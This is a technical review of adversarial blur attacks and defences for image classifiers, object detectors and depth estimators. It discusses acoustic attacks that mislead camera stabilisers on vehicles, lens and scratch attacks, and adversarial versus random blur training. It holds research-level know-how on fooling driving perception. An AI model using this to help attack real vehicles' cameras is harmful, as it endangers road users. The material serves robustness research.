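LensAttack searches only over focal length. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues tried nine settings with different amounts of blur and picked the one that brought the target's estimated distance closest to the intended value while disturbing the rest of the picture least. This lowered the average error of targeted attacks by 6.26%. The earlier paper *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) suggests blur detectors as a defence, because strong lenses tend to leave part of the picture out of focus.

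The October 2026 tests in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* include a simulated LensAttack and plain Gaussian blur. The strongest lens setting lowered the detection score (mean average precision) of CRN from 47.3 to 36.6 and of RADIANT from 36.3 to 27.0. The strongest Gaussian blur lowered the scores to 35.3 and 27.2. For Cam&mmWave, which estimates depth, LensAttack nearly quadrupled the average error and Gaussian blur raised it about fivefold.

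The strength settings of the two attacks are not comparable, but blur without magnification can lower the detection score as much as the lens can. The two scores may level off at similar values because the attacks alter only the front camera's pictures. If so, the remaining score comes largely from the car's other cameras, and the front view may already be nearly useless to the detector.

A damaged lens can also mislead a depth model without defocus or magnification. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) uses a small scratch on the lens or its cover to produce streaks of light that shift the estimated depth. Someone who notices a streak may think it is flare from a worn or dirty lens.

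## Checking whether the blur could come from a real camera

ABBA, the motion-blur attack on single photographs, is much less effective when every instant of the exposure must be weighted equally. Guo and colleagues found that its success rate on Inception-v3 then falls from 65.3% to 36.4%, even though it still searches for the movement.

ABBA spaces its copies of the picture evenly along a straight path, so each weight represents the share of the exposure that the image spends at one position. In an exposure of 1/15 of a second, 15 equal weights give each position 4.4 milliseconds. If the first copy has a weight of 0.4, the image stays there for 27 milliseconds and covers the rest of the path in the remaining 40. A hand that slips partway through the exposure can cause this. Hand movement cannot produce a weight of zero in the middle of the path, because a moving object cannot skip a position.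 A zero there would require the shutter to close and reopen during the exposure, or the light to go out for a moment.

ABBA also gives the object and the background separate weights. An ordinary shutter exposes both regions alike, so their weights can differ only if the two regions changed speed at different times, as when a car brakes while the camera turns steadily.

Equal weights therefore exclude some real blur, since hands and cars change speed. They also allow some blur that no camera makes, because the object and background can still separate and leave a dark gap, and the picture can still shift by 120 pixels. So the 36.4% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much real camera blur could affect this network.

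### Separating the search from the blur

The search may contribute little to the remaining 36.4%. The table compares the searched blurs, all made for Inception-v3, with two blurs that involved no search.

| Blur | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched motion and weights | 65.3% | 31.1% | 30.0% |
| Searched motion, equal weights | 36.4% | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| Gaussian blur, no search | 34.7% | 22.7% | 18.4% |
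| Disk defocus, no search | 30.0% | 16.8% | 11.1% |

With equal weights, the searched motion does about as much damage as plain Gaussian blur on all three networks. But the two blurs have different shapes and strengths, so the match could be a coincidence. A random-blur control would settle the matter. A full set of controls would separate four effects:

| Success rates to compare | What the difference measures |
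|---|---|
| Sharp pictures and random steady motion | Harm from ordinary blur of this strength |
| Random and searched steady motion | Gain from searching for the movement |
| Searched motion with equal and with random weights | Harm from uneven weights as such |
| Searched motion with random and with searched weights | Gain from searching for the weights |

The published gap of 28.9 points between equal and free weights combines the last two effects. The number of random draws also matters, because a single draw per picture estimates the harm from typical blur, while picking the worst of many draws is already a simple search for harmful blur.

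DeblurGANv2, a deblurring network, was trained on averaged video frames, which resemble steady camera blur. When Guo and colleagues ran it on the attacked pictures, it undid 75% of the successful equal-weight attacks on Inception-ResNet-v2 but only 39% of the successful full attacks. This is some indirect evidence that tuned weights produce blur unlike a camera's, but the figures for Inception-v3 were much closer, at 58% and 52%.

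### Moving a camera along the computed path

A more direct check is to move a camera as the attack prescribes and see whether the resulting picture still fools the model. Guo and colleagues did this in AirSim, a simulator for vehicles and drones, using a neighbourhood with 70 parked cars. For each car they chose a view that the network classified correctly and computed a harmful blur with equal weights and one movement for the whole picture. They then converted the shift in the picture into a distance for the camera to travel:

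$$\Delta X = \frac{Z\,\Delta x}{f}$$

Here $Z$ is the distance to the car, which the simulator supplies, $\Delta x$ is the shift in pixels and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. The simulated camera moved in a straight line to the computed end point, taking pictures on the way. The replayed blur was the average of these pictures.

| Network | Computed blur | Replayed blur |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (attacked) | 97.6% | 85.3% |
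| Inception-v4 | 87.8% | 9.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 82.9% | 14.6% |
| Xception | 90.2% | 11.0% |

These percentages fit 82 trials, not 70, so some cars may have appeared more than once.

The replay is fairly good evidence that the search matters. It tuned the path only to Inception-v3, so for the other three networks that path was close to an arbitrary movement of the same length, and they misclassified at most 15% of the replayed pictures. If Inception-v3 reacts similarly to arbitrary movements, the search accounts for most of the 85.3% measured on that network. But Inception-v3 may have classified many of the sharp views correctly by only a small margin, and if so, almost any movement could have changed its answer. Sliding the camera the same distance in random directions would test this.

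The computed blur's frequent success in fooling the other networks is harder to explain. The computed version shifts the whole scene equally, while a sliding camera shifts near objects more than far ones. The camera also records new scenery at the edge of the frame, where a shifted copy of a picture leaves an empty strip. Software that fills this strip with black would darken one side of the picture, which could mislead any network. But the same strip would have appeared in the tests on photographs, where equal-weight blur fooled two of these networks only about a fifth of the time.

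Using cars as the test objects may have raised all the computed success rates, because ImageNet has separate classes for sports cars, convertibles, minivans and several other kinds of car. A blur that changes the prediction from one of these classes to another counts as a success, even though the network still predicts a kind of car.

The simulator test covers the geometry of the camera's movement but not its speed, because the simulated world can be paused between pictures. Suppose the camera has a 60-degree field of view and the car is 10 m away. To shift the picture by 10% of its width, the camera must move 1.2 m sideways. The 40% shift that ABBA allowed in its main experiments requires 4.6 m. To cover these distances within 1/15 of a second, the camera would have to travel at about 62 km/h and 250 km/h. A camera on a car could reach the lower speed, but a person holding a phone could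 reach neither. Turning the camera would shift the picture much more easily, but the replay did not include rotation.

Guo and colleagues also tried the attack with a phone. They photographed a cup, computed a blur to fool Inception-v3, and took a second picture with a longer exposure while moving the phone in the computed direction. The network misclassified both the image with the computed blur and the photo with the real blur. They found a suitable length of movement by trial, without measuring the distance to the cup.

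The supplement shows four more phone examples but gives no success rate. The trial shows that a hand-held camera can produce a blur that fools this network, which earlier tests of ordinary blur already made likely. It doesn't show how often the computed direction works, or whether it works better than another direction. Moving the camera the same distance ten times per object in the computed direction and ten times in random directions would have answered both questions.

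### What an image-quality score measures

To judge whether their pictures look natural, Guo and colleagues used BRISQUE, the score from the tracking tests on which lower is better. It needs no sharp original for comparison. BRISQUE first expresses the brightness of each pixel relative to its surroundings:

$$\hat I(p) = \frac{I(p)-\mu(p)}{\sigma(p)+C}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and spread of brightness around pixel $p$, and $C$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In undistorted photographs, these values and the relations between neighbouring ones follow regular patterns, which noise and blur disturb. A statistical model trained on people's quality ratings converts the disturbance into a score.

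BRISQUE gives better scores to pictures whose local contrast resembles that of a clean photograph. This makes it a poor test of whether a real camera could have produced the blur, because real blur also changes local contrast, and a genuine shaky photograph can score badly. An average of two sharp copies of a picture, one shifted from the other, may score better because it keeps many crisp edges, even though a camera could make it only by opening its shutter twice.

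In the ABBA results, BRISQUE scores conflict with visible image quality in two places. ABBA's scores stayed low, which indicates good quality, as its success rate rose, although Guo and colleagues found that looser limits made the pictures visibly worse. They also saw obvious, unrealistic patterns in the pictures from TI-DIM, the noise attack that transferred best, but at higher transfer rates TI-DIM got better BRISQUE scores than ABBA.

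The score also doesn't measure whether a person can still recognise the object, because it doesn't take the object or its correct label into account. A clean photograph of a different object would score well. Measuring recognition requires human volunteers, and the ABBA experiments had none. A useful study would show volunteers the attacked pictures, random blurs of the same strength and real shaky photographs, and ask them to name the object. If people fail on the same pictures as the network, the blur has destroyed the information. Asking them separately whether each picture came straight from a camera would test realism independently of legibility.

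### Blur from a misled stabiliser

An attacker may be able to use sound to make a camera's stabiliser blur the picture. Many stabilisers rely on motion sensors with tiny moving parts, and certain sounds make these parts vibrate. The motion sensor then registers movement that never happened, and the stabiliser shifts the lens or the image sensor to cancel it, which can blur the picture even when the camera is still.

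*Poltergeist* modelled three kinds of blur from such false readings: straight streaks, streaks that point towards the centre of the picture, and arcs around a centre of rotation. The model averages the instants of the exposure with equal weights and assumes that the stabiliser follows its sensors perfectly. In simulation, the attack tuned the blur on 400 road pictures to make a detector miss an object, report one that wasn't there, or mislabel one. The researchers then played sound at a phone in a moving car and ran the detector Faster R-CNN on the phone's video. The table gives the simulated results for Faster R-CNN, with ranges covering two picture collections.

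| Goal | Simulated, any suitable object | Simulated, one specified object | Measured on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | not applicable | 100% | 98.3% |
| Create an object | 95.9–96.9% | 37.9–40.9% | 43.7% |
| Change a label | 95.5–97.2% | 20.5–30.6% | 43.1% |

Nearly all the phone attacks aimed at a specified object, such as a truck, so the third column is the fairer comparison. There, the real attack did about as well as the simulation, or better. But the measured figures come from only 12 video clips, one for each goal in each of four scenes. The clips contain 1,800 frames, but neighbouring frames within a clip are nearly identical. The success rate for creating an object ranged from 17.1% in one scene to 75.7% in another.

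A strong enough blur hides any object from people as well as from detectors, so the near-perfect rate for hiding objects is little evidence of how well the search works. *Poltergeist* describes a preliminary test with an image editor's blur filters, in which a detector reported people, boats and cars in blurred regions that meant nothing to a human. The published rates include no comparison with random blurs of equal strength.

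In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) designed a printed patch that is harmless in a sharp picture but misleads a detector once sound has blurred the picture in a particular way, and they tested it with a real camera. With the patch on a stop sign, the attack hid the sign in every frame of the best 150-frame stretch. In a control without the patch, similar levels of sound hid it in only 3.3% of frames, so blur caused by disturbing the stabiliser is not always enough to hide an object. *Poltergeist* reached 98.3% by tuning the blur to each scene, and its blur may also have been stronger.

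Zhu and colleagues also measured how often ordinary driving triggers the patches. On three road surfaces, vibration triggered the patches that hide objects in an average of 0.2% of frames and the patches that create objects in 2.2%. The blur that triggers them is physically possible but rarely occurs by accident, at least at the low speeds tested.

#### Why vibration leaves a double edge

When Bouzidi and colleagues attacked pedestrian trackers, they used a vibration kernel with most of its weight at the two ends. Its shape follows from how the speed of the image changes during a swing. Let the position be $x(t)=\alpha\sin(\omega t)$, where $\alpha$ is the amplitude and $\omega$ sets how fast the image swings. Its speed at position $x$ is

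$$|v(x)| = \omega\sqrt{\alpha^2-x^2}$$

The image crosses a short stretch $dx$ in a time of $dx/|v(x)|$, and it does so twice per cycle. A cycle lasts $2\pi/\omega$, so the share of time spent in that stretch is

$$p(x)\,dx = \frac{2\,dx/|v(x)|}{2\pi/\omega} = \frac{dx}{\pi\sqrt{\alpha^2-x^2}}$$

The kernel's shape doesn't depend on the rate of vibration, provided the exposure covers a whole number of cycles or a great many of them. A bright line that swings across five pixels leaves about 30%, 14%, 13%, 14% and 30% of its light on them, while steady motion would leave 20% on each. The vibration therefore produces two copies of the line with a fainter streak between them.

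These weights are uneven across the picture even though each instant of the exposure contributes equally. A real camera can record this blur, but a rule requiring equal weights at evenly spaced positions would reject it.

#### Comparing the formula with recorded blur

A kernel measured from photographs avoids some of this guesswork. Zhu and colleagues took a sharp picture $v$ and a picture $u$ of the same scene that sound had blurred, and searched for the kernel $h$ that best turns one into the other:

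$$\min_h\;\big\|u-(v^{\gamma}*h)^{1/\gamma}\big\|_2$$

They then reduced the kernel to a length and a direction and designed the patch around blur that the camera had actually produced.

The exponent $\gamma$, set to 2.2, is used to convert the stored pixel values to light before blurring and back again afterwards. This is needed because a camera sensor adds up light, but picture files don't store brightness in proportion to light. Suppose a street lamp with a stored value of 255 moves across 15 positions on a black background. Averaging the stored values gives a streak of brightness 17, but averaging the light gives about 74. ABBA's published formula averages the stored values without this correction, so it would make the streaks from bright lights much too faint. The error is worst at night, when exposures are long and real motion blur is most common.

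The number of copies in the average also needs checking. Bouzidi and colleagues use 10 copies per frame. If the first copy lies at the midpoint of the swing, the 10 copies fall at only five positions, two at each. At the largest displacement they allow, the middle three positions are about 34 pixels apart in a frame 1,920 pixels wide. A real vibration would fill these gaps with blur, but the simulation can leave five separate ghost images of each pedestrian.

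Bouzidi and colleagues judged 10 copies sufficient. Rendering the final blur again with several hundred copies would show whether the tracker still fails. ABBA's 15 copies need the same check because they can be 8 pixels apart in a much smaller picture. The losses that Bouzidi and colleagues report for vibration blur, 5 to 19 points of the combined tracking score, all come from simulation. They took the blur limits from earlier camera experiments but did not record any attacked video.

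#### Shaking the camera directly

*Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect in a physical experiment. The researchers filmed 100 pictures on a monitor while sound shook the camera, then ran the detector YOLO11 on the video. At the most harmful pitches, YOLO11's detection rate fell by nearly 10% and its average confidence by more than 7%. Most other pitches had little effect.

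The camera had no stabiliser and was fixed rigidly to the loudspeaker, so the experiment tested direct shaking. It doesn't show that sound can mislead a stabiliser or blur images from a distance. The detection rate, which is the share of the detector's reports with a confidence of at least 0.5, is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a confident report of an object that isn't there raises it.

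Sound can also move a whole camera mount, as in the gimbal attack *Banshee*. *Poltergeist* suggests sharpening the picture in software as a second line of defence, but the movements in *Banshee* are much larger than those that cause typical blur, which limits what the software can repair.

### Preset blur on a car's camera

Some vision systems fail badly under motion blur that nobody has tuned. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* added streaks of fixed length and direction to the front-camera pictures of nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. It tested two object detectors and three depth-estimation models, all of which also receive radar data. The next table gives the change from the sharp pictures in mean average precision for the detectors and in average error for the depth models. It gives a range for RC-PDA because the study lists two sets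 of results for that model.

| Model | Horizontal, 20 pixels | Vertical, 20 pixels | Vertical, 80 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (detection) | −15% | −20% | −25% |
| CRN (detection) | −14% | −14% | −25% |
| Cam&mmWave (depth error) | +146% | +251% | +412% |
| DORN (depth error) | +47% | +104% | +333% |
| RC-PDA (depth error) | +39 to +44% | +37 to +48% | +116 to +175% |

The 251% rise in depth error that the study's summary reports for the weakest vertical blur applies only to Cam&mmWave, the most sensitive model. The other depth errors rose by 37% to 104%, which is still a large loss of accuracy for a car that must judge distances.

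Radar did little to make up for the blurred camera images. The models rely mostly on the camera's denser information. Removing 70% of the radar points while keeping the images sharp lowered CRN's detection score only from 57.5 to 55.9.

These streaks pass the simplest physical tests because they are straight, have equal weights and cover the whole picture. The nuScenes pictures are 1,600 pixels wide, so a 20-pixel streak covers 1.25% of the width. One-handed phone shake at 1/15 of a second covers about 0.7%, as calculated earlier. Even the 80-pixel streak is within the displacement limit that Bouzidi and colleagues set for a stabiliser, which would allow 48 pixels in each direction. The lengths are therefore possible for a shaken camera or a misled stabiliser, though long for a well-mounted camera in daylight. Software added all the blur, and the study did not measure how often cars record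 streaks like these.

The results also suggest when an attacker would gain from searching for the most damaging blur. At 20 pixels, vertical blur raised DORN's error more than twice as much as horizontal blur did, so choosing the direction would help. In detection, choosing the type of blur would help less when the blur is heavy. At the strongest setting, RADIANT's score was about 27 and CRN's was about 35 or 36, whether the blur was vertical, horizontal, radial or rotational. A comparison between searched and random blur should therefore use mild blur, where the scores can still fall further.

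## Training on adversarial blur and the cost on sharp images

Adversarial blur training is worth the extra computation only if it works better than training on randomly chosen blur and doesn't reduce accuracy on sharp images by much. Few studies test both conditions.

### The training loop

One round of training has four steps:

1. Take a batch of sharp pictures with their labels, and set some aside to stay sharp.
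2. For each of the others, search the allowed blur set for the blur with the highest loss, without changing the model's weights.
3. Keep those blurs and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the whole batch.
4. Move on to the next batch and search again, because the new weights may have a different worst blur.

If the loop blurs a share $\alpha$ of the pictures, the training objective from the first section gains a term for the sharp ones:

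$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,J\big(f_w(x),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\theta\in\Theta}J\big(f_w(b_\theta(x)),y\big)\Big]$$

The training loss needs a separate term for sharp images even if the allowed blur set includes "no blur", since a search for high loss will rarely return that option.

There are several ways to do the search in step 2. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, take seven gradient steps per picture. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, vary only the length of a horizontal streak, so they try every even length up to 14 pixels. They point out that a neural network's loss need not rise steadily with blur, so the longest streak may not be the worst. A third option is to draw $k$ blurs at random and train on the one with the highest loss.

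The compute depends on how many times the search runs the model. A forward pass computes the model's answer, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as long. Trying a random blur requires one forward pass, and a gradient step requires one of each. The table gives the training time as a multiple of training on one random blur per picture, not counting the time to make the blurs.

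| $k$ | Worst of $k$ random draws | $k$ gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 6 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 |

A one-day training run would therefore take more than four days if each blur is the worst of 10 draws, and 11 days if it is found with 10 gradient steps. The search doesn't need gradients for the model's weights, and skipping them reduces the 11 days to about 7.7. Keeping half the images sharp saves nearly half the time.

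Extra random draws soon bring little benefit. If we rank the allowed blurs for a picture from lowest to highest loss, the worst of $k$ draws lies on average a fraction $k/(k+1)$ of the way up, which is 50% for one draw, 83% for five and 91% for ten. Going from five draws to ten takes 1.6 times the compute and gains only eight percentage points.

Adversarial training can be slow even on a small dataset. Wong and Kolter's took 28 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10, after 22 hours spent training the network that makes the corrupted pictures. ImageNet has about 25 times as many pictures, each with about 50 times as many pixels. Choosing random augmentations can also be slow. Sayed and Brostow note that AutoAugment, which searches for the best mix of augmentations for a whole dataset, needs 15,000 hours on one graphics card for ImageNet.

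Making the blurs once, before training, takes much less compute. With ABBA's limit of 10 rounds, blurring 0.2 million pictures takes at most 2 million forward and backward passes, about as many as one and a half ordinary epochs on ImageNet. But the search tunes each blur to one fixed model. Because ABBA's success rate falls by about half on other networks, many of these blurs will probably stop being especially harmful as training changes the weights.

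The largest allowed blur matters more in adversarial training than in random training, because the adversarial search tends to favour severe blurs. If a blur makes the object unrecognisable to a person, the model can lower its loss only by relying on the background or memorising the picture. Clarysse and colleagues checked that the birds in their pictures stayed recognisable with streaks of 20 pixels, then set the limit at 15. But ordinary hand shake leaves a streak of only about 2 pixels in a small picture, so training mostly on 15-pixel streaks may include few blurs of the kind cameras usually record.

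### ABBA as training material

Guo and colleagues tested whether training on ABBA-blurred pictures makes a network more robust to blur. They trained Inception-ResNet-v2 on 1.1 million clean ImageNet pictures, then repeated the training with 0.2 million ABBA-blurred pictures added. On the motion blur in ImageNet-C, the error rate fell from 73.0% to 53.2%.

This is a large improvement, but the experiment can't show that the search caused it, because Guo and colleagues didn't train a comparison network on 0.2 million randomly blurred pictures. Vasiljevic and colleagues had already shown that training on ordinary blur helps a great deal, and ImageNet-C's motion blur consists of straight streaks, much like ABBA's. Guo and colleagues also don't report accuracy on sharp pictures, so we don't know how much the training lowered it, if at all.

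The larger training set has 1.3 million pictures, close to the total of about 1.28 million in ImageNet's standard training set, so its blurred pictures may have been made from photographs missing from the clean set. If so, the second network was also trained on about 18% more photographs.

The starting error of 73.0% is surprisingly high. ResNet-50 is less accurate than Inception-ResNet-v2 on sharp pictures, but it gets only about 61% of the motion-blurred ones wrong, according to the error rates published with ImageNet-C. Guo and colleagues may have trained their network for less time than usual. They may also have enlarged ImageNet-C's 224-pixel pictures to the 299 pixels that Inception-ResNet-v2 normally takes, which would lengthen every streak by a third. Either way, the high starting error leaves more room for improvement.

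### What random blur achieves, and what it costs

Vasiljevic and colleagues give the clearest figures for training without a search. They fine-tuned VGG-16 for three passes through ImageNet on several mixtures of sharp and blurred images. The table shows top-5 accuracy.

| Fine-tuned on | Sharp | Defocus, radius 4 | Defocus, radius 8 | Camera shake | Horizontal streak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original network) | 90.88% | 81.48% | 60.97% | 69.02% | 83.32% |
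| Sharp and radius 4 | 91.36% | 89.84% | 66.90% | 73.18% | 81.09% |
| Sharp and radius 8 | 91.03% | 85.39% | 87.88% | 79.60% | 80.62% |
| Sharp and camera shake | 90.56% | 87.79% | 82.36% | 88.84% | 88.52% |
| Radius 8 only | 16.10% | 67.03% | 88.43% | 60.52% | 28.02% |

Training on random camera shake gave the broadest protection, probably because the 100 random paths bend in many directions. It raised accuracy on every blur, including defocus, and lowered accuracy on sharp pictures by only 0.32 points. Two of the other mixtures improved accuracy on sharp pictures, so the extra training may help by itself, and the true loss from adding blur may be a little larger. A fairer baseline would be a network given the same extra training on sharp pictures alone.

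The second row of the table shows a common failure, robustness to only one size of blur. Training on radius 4 recovered most of the accuracy lost at that radius, but only a fifth of the loss at radius 8. A test at the training radius alone would not have shown this. Models trained on motion streaks need the same check, with several lengths and directions absent from the training data.

The network trained only on images blurred at radius 8 was about half a percentage point more accurate on that blur than the network also trained on sharp images, but its accuracy on sharp images fell to 16.10%.

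A recent vision transformer didn't suffer this collapse. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with Gaussian blur. Despite the title, they used fixed blurs and didn't search for adversarial ones. Accuracy on new blurred pictures rose from 64.9% to 72.5% after training with a blur standard deviation of 1 pixel, and to 75.3% with 4 pixels. Accuracy on sharp pictures changed little or not at all, though they don't give the figures.

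The difference from VGG-16 probably comes more from the amount of training than from the type of network. Gao and colleagues trained their model on at most 100,000 blurred pictures, counting repeats, at a low learning rate, while Vasiljevic and colleagues used nearly 4 million. Brief fine-tuning may improve accuracy on blurred images before it reduces accuracy on sharp ones. But Gao and colleagues used only 1,000 pictures to measure accuracy on blur. If their sharp test was equally small, it could easily have missed a one-point drop in accuracy.

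Training on blur improved accuracy on blurred pictures but left accuracy on noisy pictures almost unchanged. Training on noise did little to improve accuracy on blurred ones.

The type of blur used in training can matter even when the goal isn't to resist blur. *AdvBlur* (2025) uses blurred retinal photographs to train classifiers for diabetic eye disease that should work across different cameras. Average accuracy on two cameras was 82.6% with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and 77.3% to 78.1% with Gaussian, box and bilateral blur. No lens blurs an image the way a median filter does, so the most realistic blur isn't always the most useful for training.

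#### Losses that an average can hide

Training on blurred pictures with their original labels may make a model rely less on the fine texture that separates similar classes, such as two breeds of terrier, even when the picture is sharp.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect such a loss. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. If accuracy on these fell by 5 points and nothing else changed, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.6 points. Top-5 accuracy, which Vasiljevic and colleagues used, is even less sensitive, because a model that confuses two terriers will usually have both among its five answers. Researchers should therefore report top-1 accuracy on sharp pictures before and after training, for each class or at least for groups of similar classes. None of these studies gives such figures.

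### Random and searched blur compared

Wong and Kolter come closest to providing the control that the ABBA test lacks. They trained a generator, a network $g$ that turns a clean picture $x$ and a list of numbers $z$ into a corrupted picture, on pairs of clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. Limiting the length of $z$ defines the allowed set:

$$S(x)=\{g(z,x):\|z\|_2\le\epsilon\}$$

The generator learned 12 corruptions at their highest severity, including defocus, motion, zoom and glass blur. Wong and Kolter then trained the same kind of classifier twice, once on random draws from this set and once on examples found by gradient search. The "new corruptions" in the table are three types that neither classifier was trained on, including Gaussian blur. The last three columns give accuracy under a 50-step gradient attack with different limits on $z$.

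| Training | Clean | Corrupted | New corruptions | Attack, limit 2.7 | Attack, limit 3.9 | Attack, limit 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Original corrupted pictures | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random draws from generator | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Searched examples from generator | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

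The search made almost no difference on ordinary corruptions. Models trained with it scored 0.2 points lower than those trained on random draws on the familiar types and 0.3 points higher on the new ones. Scores on clean pictures fell by 0.6 points with the search and 0.7 without. The search clearly helped only against an attacker, by 12.2 points at the widest limit.

For blur, the benefit against an attacker may be smaller. Wong and Kolter found that all the defocus and motion blur in their data lay within a limit of 5, while fog, frost, snow and glass blur lay beyond it. At the two limits below 5, the search gained 3.5 and 2.8 points. These limits also include other mild corruptions, so the figures are only a rough guide to blur alone.

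The generator improved accuracy more than the search did. Training on random samples from the generator gave accuracy 3.9 points higher on clean images and 2.8 points higher on corrupted ones than training on the original corrupted pictures. Those pictures were all at the highest severity. The generator can also produce milder versions and mixtures, and this variety probably helped.

These results are limited evidence about camera blur because CIFAR-10's pictures are only 32 pixels wide and the published accuracies combine blur with weather and digital corruptions. The attack also searches through a neural network, so it may exploit that network's flaws, as the defocus attack seems to do with CoCNet. Part of the 12-point gain could be resistance to those flaws. This is still the best available comparison, and it gives little reason to expect a search to help with accidental blur.

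Training on adversarial noise is a poor substitute for training on the corruptions themselves. Two noise-trained networks in the same study scored 90.8% and 89.7% on clean pictures but 74.4% and 71.2% on corrupted ones. Wong and Kolter caution that these networks were trained for a different purpose and had no access to corrupted pictures.

Other studies train on difficult natural changes to images without isolating blur. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), classifiers became more robust when the model generating the changes had trained for longer and reproduced them more accurately. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents this approach as an alternative to training against small, norm-limited noise. Both suggest that making the allowed blurs realistic deserves as much effort as searching for the most harmful ones.

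Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) do report an advantage on ordinary corruptions in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*. Their method searches over the parameters of networks that alter pictures. When combined with AugMix and DeepAugment, two earlier augmentation methods, it beat the best previous average on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C. So a search can help with more than worst-case corruptions, at least when it adds variety to other augmentations. That average covers all the corruptions, so it doesn't show how much the search helps with blur.

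No published study appears to train one model on random camera blur and another on searched camera blur at ImageNet scale and report clean accuracy for each. Such a study should give both methods the same compute. Training on the worst of 10 draws takes 4.3 times as long as training on one random draw, so the study should allow the random-blur model up to 4.3 times as much training.

### When the search makes a model worse

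With very little data, adversarial training can increase errors even under the blur it trains for. Clarysse and colleagues showed this with pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto random backgrounds. They blurred only the bird, as if it had moved, and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Adversarial training reduced errors under the worst blur when they used 50 training pictures, but slightly increased them when they used 20.

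To see why, they separated two kinds of error. A model fails the blur test if it gets the sharp picture wrong, or if some allowed blur changes its answer. Therefore

$$\text{error under worst blur}\;\le\;\text{error on sharp pictures}+\text{share of answers that blur can change}$$

With 20 pictures, adversarial training made the answers a little more stable, but errors on sharp pictures rose by more than stability improved. A model that always answered "waterbird" would be perfectly stable but wrong half the time. Reporting both stability and errors on sharp pictures therefore shows whether a model that seems more robust has become worse at recognition.

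Clarysse and colleagues also proved that this can happen in a simple linear model. One feature separates the two classes by a distance $r$, and the other $d-1$ features are random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. There are $n$ training examples, fewer than the number of noise features. The attack can move the useful feature towards the other class by up to $\epsilon_{tr}$ in training and $\epsilon_{te}$ in testing. The error under attack is then

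$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r/2-\epsilon_{tr}}{\varphi}\right),\qquad \varphi\approx\frac{\sigma}{r/2-\epsilon_{te}}\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{n}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In one of their experiments, $r=12$, $\sigma=1$, $d=1{,}000$, $n=50$ and $\epsilon_{te}=4$, which makes $\varphi$ about 2.2. Ordinary training, with $\epsilon_{tr}=0$, gives an error of about 0.4%. Training against the full attack, with $\epsilon_{tr}=4$, raises this to about 19%.

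The search weakens the useful feature in every training example, so the model gives it less weight and relies more on chance patterns in the noise. Motion blur on a bird is similar because it removes detail from the bird and leaves the background sharp. Chance patterns become less reliable with more examples, so the problem is unlikely to matter for ImageNet, but it could matter for someone adapting a model to a rare species or a factory defect using a few dozen photographs. Random blur would weaken the useful detail less often and so might be safer there, but the bird experiments didn't include it.

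### Deblurring the picture first

A system can use a deblurring network to try to restore each picture before classifying it. This leaves the classifier unchanged but requires running a second network on every picture. Adversarial blur training adds computation only during training.

Guo and colleagues tested this defence with the original DeblurGANv2 and with a version retrained on ABBA's pictures. The table shows the success rates of full ABBA and its equal-weight version, both aimed at Inception-v3.

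| Blur | Network | No deblurring | DeblurGANv2 | Retrained on ABBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | Inception-v3 | 65.3% | 31.4% | 22.9% |
| ABBA | Inception-v4 | 31.1% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| ABBA | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 30.0% | 18.4% | 16.8% |
| Equal weights | Inception-v3 | 36.4% | 15.2% | 26.4% |
| Equal weights | Inception-v4 | 20.8% | 10.0% | 18.1% |
| Equal weights | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 18.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% |

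Retraining strengthened the defence against ABBA but removed much of the protection against equal-weight blur, the more realistic of the two. On Inception-v3, equal-weight blur's success rate rose from 15.2% to 26.4%, higher than ABBA's 22.9%.

Combining ABBA with deblurring seems to worsen results on accidental blur, although Guo and colleagues call the combination promising. On the two networks that ABBA didn't target, retraining reduced ABBA's success by less than 2 points but increased the success of equal-weight blur by 8 to 9 points. The retrained network may have become worse at handling ordinary blur, much as VGG-16 became worse at handling sharp pictures when it trained only on defocus. Retraining on both kinds of blur might prevent this.

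Even the gains against ABBA may be overstated, because the attack didn't account for the deblurring network. DeblurGANv2 is a neural network, so a white-box attacker could pass gradients through it and search for blur that survives deblurring. Guo and colleagues also found that the original DeblurGANv2 removed less of ABBA's effect as the kernel grew from 15 to 35 weights. They don't report how deblurring affects the classification of sharp pictures, which it could harm by adding false detail.

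Vasiljevic and colleagues compared deblurring images before classifying them with fine-tuning the classifier on sharp and blurred images. The fine-tuned classifier did better on blurred images than the original classifier did on deblurred ones, even when a leading deblurring method had the exact blur kernel. Deblurring methods have improved since 2016, but a real system also has to estimate the kernel, which makes restoration harder.

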